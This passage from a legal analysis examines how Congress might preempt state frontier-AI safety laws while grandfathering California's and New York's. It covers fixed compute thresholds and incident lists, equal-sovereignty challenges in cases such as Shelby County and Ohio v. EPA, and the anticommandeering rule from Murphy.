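The startup's model is more capable than the one that worried legislators, but its training used only a fifth of the operations that would trigger the law. The video model poses little of the danger the law addresses, yet its maker has to file reports. The size of the error depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency only doubled each year, the dangerous level would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations after three years. If it rose sixfold each year, the level would fall below 5 × 10²³.

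The state could solve the video company's problem by choosing not to enforce the law against it, but it could not easily apply the law to the startup. Lowering the threshold would extend the law to developers it had never covered, much as Hawaii's 1978 amendment did with union health plans, and a court would probably treat that as a substantive change. Under a freeze like Hawaii's, the regular reviews of definitions that SB 53 requires could produce recommendations but no enforceable changes. Developers could also plan around a fixed threshold, as some Hawaii employers seem to have done with the 20-hour rule.

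A fixed list of reportable incidents would have the same weakness. Suppose the law requires a report when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A competitor could copy many of the model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers and training another model on them. The developer would not have to report this because no one stole the weights, and adding such copying to the list would create a new duty.

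#### Ways to avoid the problem

A state that expects a freeze can write standards that adjust automatically, as Hawaii did with its health benefits. For example, an AI law could cover any model that matches the average score of last year's ten most capable models on a set of public tests. This would work only while the tests remained useful, and a company might argue that replacing them amounted to an amendment.

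Congress can also avoid the problem through the wording of the exemption. It could protect a state's law and any later amendments on the same subject, or apply the cutoff date only to the statute and not to the regulations under it, as EPA reads one clause of the chemicals law. Companies would then be less certain about their future obligations, and that certainty is much of what they want from preemption.

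Congress could adopt a compromise modeled on the Clean Air Act. States that already have frontier AI laws could update them with a federal agency's approval, anyone who objects would bear the burden of proof, and other states could adopt identical rules. That would limit the number of different standards while still giving the other 47 states a role. In 2025, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn California's Clean Air Act waivers. To prevent a repeat, Congress could state that the agency's approvals are not rules under that act, although a later Congress could still change the law through ordinary legislation.

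## May Congress let some states keep laws that others may not pass?

A grandfather clause for frontier AI laws would leave California and New York with a power that Congress had taken from most other states. States left out of such clauses have argued that they are unconstitutional. Federal appeals courts have so far rejected the argument, and the Supreme Court has declined to take it up. The Court did strike down the 1992 sports-betting ban, which had a grandfather clause, but it objected to Congress telling state legislatures what laws they could not pass, not to the clause.

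### Where the equality objection comes from

The objection rests on equal sovereignty, the idea that every state has the same power to govern itself. The principle grew out of disputes over new states. When Congress let Oklahoma join the Union, it required the state to keep its capital in Guthrie until 1913. Oklahoma moved the capital to Oklahoma City in 1910, and the Supreme Court upheld the move in *Coyle v. Smith* (1911). The Court reasoned that Congress could not choose an existing state's capital, so it could not dictate a new state's capital as a condition of entry, because otherwise the states would be "unequal in power". But the Court also suggested that Congress could attach a condition that amounted to a regulation of commerce, since Congress may regulate commerce in any state.

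In 1966 the Court treated the principle as a rule only about admitting states to the Union. It upheld the Voting Rights Act, which required certain states, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) applied the principle more broadly and struck down, by 5 votes to 4, the formula that determined which states needed approval. The majority accepted that Congress may treat states differently, but only if the difference is "sufficiently related to the problem that it targets". The formula, which Congress had renewed in 2006, relied on voting data from the 1960s and 1970s.

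Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that many federal laws treat states unequally. One of her examples was the grandfather clause in the sports-betting ban, and she asked whether such provisions were still safe. In *Inventing equal sovereignty*, law professor Leah Litman argues that one useful test of the equal sovereignty principle is whether it fits what Congress has done over the years. A long record of unequal laws would undercut the majority's claim to be following tradition.

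### New Jersey's case against Nevada's exemption

New Jersey legalized sports betting in 2012, long after its one-year window to do so had closed, and the sports leagues sued. The state argued that the federal ban was unconstitutional, partly because it let Nevada license betting that New Jersey could not. The Third Circuit rejected that argument in *National Collegiate Athletic Ass'n v. Governor of New Jersey* (2013), less than three months after the Supreme Court decided *Shelby County*.

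The judges distinguished commerce from elections because the Voting Rights Act intruded on a subject that the framers meant to leave to the states, while the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The framers required uniform treatment of the states for import duties and ports but wrote no such limit into the Commerce Clause. National commerce rules also tend to affect some states more than others.

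New Jersey argued that Congress may treat states unequally only to remedy a local evil. The court considered that only one of the valid reasons for unequal treatment. It added that the ban would pass even the *Shelby County* test, because Congress wanted to stop state-approved betting from spreading and had no need to end it where it already existed. This reasoning would protect almost any grandfather clause, since Congress can usually describe its goal as stopping the spread of something. A more skeptical court might ask why Congress could tolerate state-approved betting in Nevada but not in other states.

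The two sides also disagreed about grandfather clauses in ordinary economic laws. The Supreme Court had upheld one that exempted established pushcart vendors from a New Orleans ban and another that exempted paper milk cartons from a Minnesota ban. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2013), which heard the betting case first, had relied on the Court's acceptance of grandfathering. New Jersey replied that the Court had approved only temporary exemptions. The Third Circuit found no such limit in the rulings, but it also thought cases about private businesses had little to do with state sovereignty.

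New Jersey's request also seemed odd to the judges. The obvious remedy for Nevada's special treatment was to end it, but New Jersey wanted the court to strike down the general ban and leave Nevada's exemption in place. Even Judge Thomas Vanaskie, who thought the ban was unconstitutional for another reason, agreed that it did not violate equal sovereignty.

New Jersey cited *Coyle* and *Shelby County* again when it asked the court to reconsider, according to the law firm Goodwin (2013). The court refused that November, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2014.

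### Ohio's case against California's emissions waiver

Ohio and 16 other states made a broader argument when they challenged the Clean Air Act's special treatment of California. They claimed that Congress may never use its commerce power to leave some states with more authority than others. They allowed one possible exception, for a problem that only one state has, such as regulating a mineral found nowhere else.

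In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit first considered whether these states could sue, since a victory would have taken power from California without giving them any. The court let them proceed because, when a plaintiff claims a right to equal treatment, a court can remedy the inequality by taking the benefit away from the favored party.

The states then lost on the merits. The court read *Shelby County* as a ruling about the Fifteenth Amendment, which, unlike the Commerce Clause, limits Congress to "appropriate legislation", in this case to protect voting rights. Even for elections, *Shelby County* had required only a good enough reason for treating states unequally. *Coyle* did not help the states either, because of what it had suggested about commerce.

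The states replied that the clauses on duties and ports limit the laws Congress itself writes and do not address whether Congress may let only some states make laws. The court accepted the distinction but still found it mildly telling that the framers had written equality rules for some subjects and not for this one. It also pointed to a clause that lets Congress permit one state to tax ships or make agreements with other governments. Congress used that power in 1790 to let Georgia, Maryland and Rhode Island tax ships.

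Finally, the states appealed to the international law of the founding era, which treated sovereign nations as equals. The court answered that, under *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the states' power over commerce yields once Congress acts. It therefore applied rational basis review, which requires only that Congress could have had a sensible reason, and the states did not argue that the waiver failed this test. In 2014, the First Circuit had rejected a similar equality claim about federal spending.

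The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the waiver fails the *Shelby County* test, because the states first raised that argument in their final brief, and the court held that this was too late. No court has decided whether a cutoff date of 1966 is still closely enough related to a present-day problem.

Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, relied on *Shelby County* in asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. The federal government and California answered that Congress has made special rules for particular states since early in the country's history (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The Department of Justice (2024) also stressed that other states may adopt California's standards, which reduces the inequality. The justices declined Ohio's request without explanation on December 16, 2024 (Clark, 2024, *Supreme Court rebuffs states' California waiver challenge*). Declining to hear a case does not endorse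 the lower court's ruling. The Court did hear an appeal by fuel companies in the same dispute, but only on whether they could sue, and ruled in 2025 that they could.

### Why the sports-betting ban fell

New Jersey lost in 2013, but the Third Circuit had suggested that a state could repeal its betting ban without "authorizing" betting. In 2014 the state repealed its ban for people 21 and older at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The leagues sued again and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* (2018) and struck down the federal act.

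The act made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" sports betting but did not make betting itself a federal crime, so a legislature broke federal law by changing its own law to allow it. The Court had already held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order states to regulate for it, a principle known as the anticommandeering rule. The Court applied the rule in 1992 to a law that pushed states to regulate radioactive waste, and in 1997 to one that made local police check the backgrounds of handgun buyers.

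The leagues argued that those laws had ordered states to act, while the betting ban only barred them from acting. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called that distinction "empty". He compared the ban to putting federal officers in state legislatures to stop members from voting. The rule also helps voters know which government to blame for a policy and keeps Congress from passing the costs of its programs to the states.

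The act would have been unconstitutional even without its grandfather clause. Alito reasoned that if Congress ordered states with legal betting to outlaw it and ordered the other states to keep their bans, the second order would intrude on the states as much as the first.

Seven justices joined the central holding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018). A majority then struck down the rest of the act, concluding that Congress would not have wanted it without the invalid parts. Nevada could still allow betting, but the act no longer protected it from competitors.

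### Commands to legislatures and rights for companies

Many valid preemption clauses also sound like orders to states. Under the 1978 law that deregulated airlines, no state could "enact or enforce" rules on airline rates, routes or services. In *Murphy* the Supreme Court explained that a clause's effect matters more than its phrasing. A preemption clause must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. The airline law gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. The ban on authorizing sports betting gave private parties no right to offer betting and put no duty on them.

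Suppose Congress wants to control safety audits of AI models. It could choose among these wordings:

| What Congress writes | Likely result under *Murphy* |
|---|---|
| No state may adopt or enforce a law requiring AI developers to undergo audits | Valid, because it frees developers from state audit rules |
| No developer is liable under a state law requiring audits | Valid, and the private right is explicit |
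| Every state must repeal its audit law | Invalid order to legislatures |
| No state may allow developers to release unaudited models | Invalid order to legislatures |
| No developer may release an unaudited model | Valid, because it regulates developers directly |

The fourth wording has the same defect as the sports-betting ban, although Congress could achieve nearly the same result with the fifth.

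Some critics called the House's 2025 AI moratorium commandeering. In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs argues that a court could instead read such a clause as giving people and companies a right to be free of state AI rules, and the airline example supports this reading. Riggs suggests that Congress remove the doubt by giving everyone immunity from liability under the state laws it wants to displace.

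A moratorium that blocks only new state laws, and so grandfathers existing ones, raises a harder problem. In an example from Riggs, California bars students from using AI to write essays, Congress imposes a moratorium, and Montana then passes the same ban. Montana students may still use AI for essays while California students may not, so the two groups seem to share no single federal right. Riggs answers that everyone has the same right not to be subject to AI laws passed after the cutoff date. This theory is plausible, since the airline law also targets certain kinds of state laws and does not protect everything an airline does. But *Murphy* did not involve a valid clause of this type, and the Court has not adopted Riggs's theory.

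Courts have also not settled how much federal regulation must accompany preemption. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the 2025 moratorium strained the limits of preemption because it would have barred state laws even where they did not conflict with any federal rule. The law firm Epstein Becker Green also sees *Murphy* as a problem for a blanket moratorium. Riggs replies that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a federal regulatory program, and that Congress can create a right without such a program. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts but set up no program to regulate contracts.

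Riggs probably has the better argument under current law, though he considers broad preemption without federal standards bad policy. The FRONTIER Act would mostly avoid the dispute by imposing federal duties, but its protection for developers too small to be subject to those duties depends on the same theory.

A ruling for the critics could affect older laws too. The Congressional Research Service notes one commentator's argument that *Murphy* casts doubt on federal limits on state taxes. The ban on taxing internet access is one such limit.

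### A clause for California and New York

A preemption clause might read, "No state may enforce a law requiring AI developers to disclose or audit catastrophic risks, except the laws of California and New York enacted before January 1, 2026." Illinois could not enforce the law it passed in 2026, and Ohio could not pass one.

The clause would probably survive *Murphy*. It frees developers from most state rules, and the exception only narrows that right. Congress would have gone too far if it had also required California and New York to keep their laws.

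The equality challenge depends on which test a court applies:

| Test | Likely result for the clause | Standing of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Survives | The D.C. Circuit applied it to California's waiver |
| *Shelby County*: "sufficiently related" | Depends on Congress's reasons | The Third Circuit said the betting exemption would pass, but the Supreme Court has not applied it to commerce laws |
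| No unequal authority at all | Falls | The D.C. Circuit rejected it |

Congress could easily give a rational reason, such as limiting developers to a few sets of rules while keeping two state laws to learn from. The *Shelby County* test would be harder to meet. California could point to the leading AI companies based there and to its law, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's case is weaker because its law resembles California's and companies have no experience complying with it. Illinois could fairly ask why its audit rule, which differs more from California's, was less worth keeping.

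Congress could make the clause easier to defend by recording its reasons, choosing a neutral cutoff date instead of naming two states, and letting other states adopt either law, as the Clean Air Act does with California's standards. It should also revisit those reasons if it renews the clause, since the Supreme Court struck down the Voting Rights Act's coverage formula after Congress renewed it without updating the facts behind it.

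Even if a challenger won, Ohio might not get the power to pass its own AI law. A court could cancel the exemption for California and New York and leave every state under the federal ban, which is the kind of remedy the D.C. Circuit had in mind when it let Ohio sue over car emissions. An AI company wanting to escape California's law would therefore have more reason to bring the case than Ohio would. Courts have not settled whether a company may make this argument, but the challenger in *Shelby County* was a county, and in 2011 the Supreme Court let a private person argue that a federal law intruded on the states' powers. Congress could reduce the uncertainty about the remedy by stating in the act what happens to the ban if a court strikes down the exemption.
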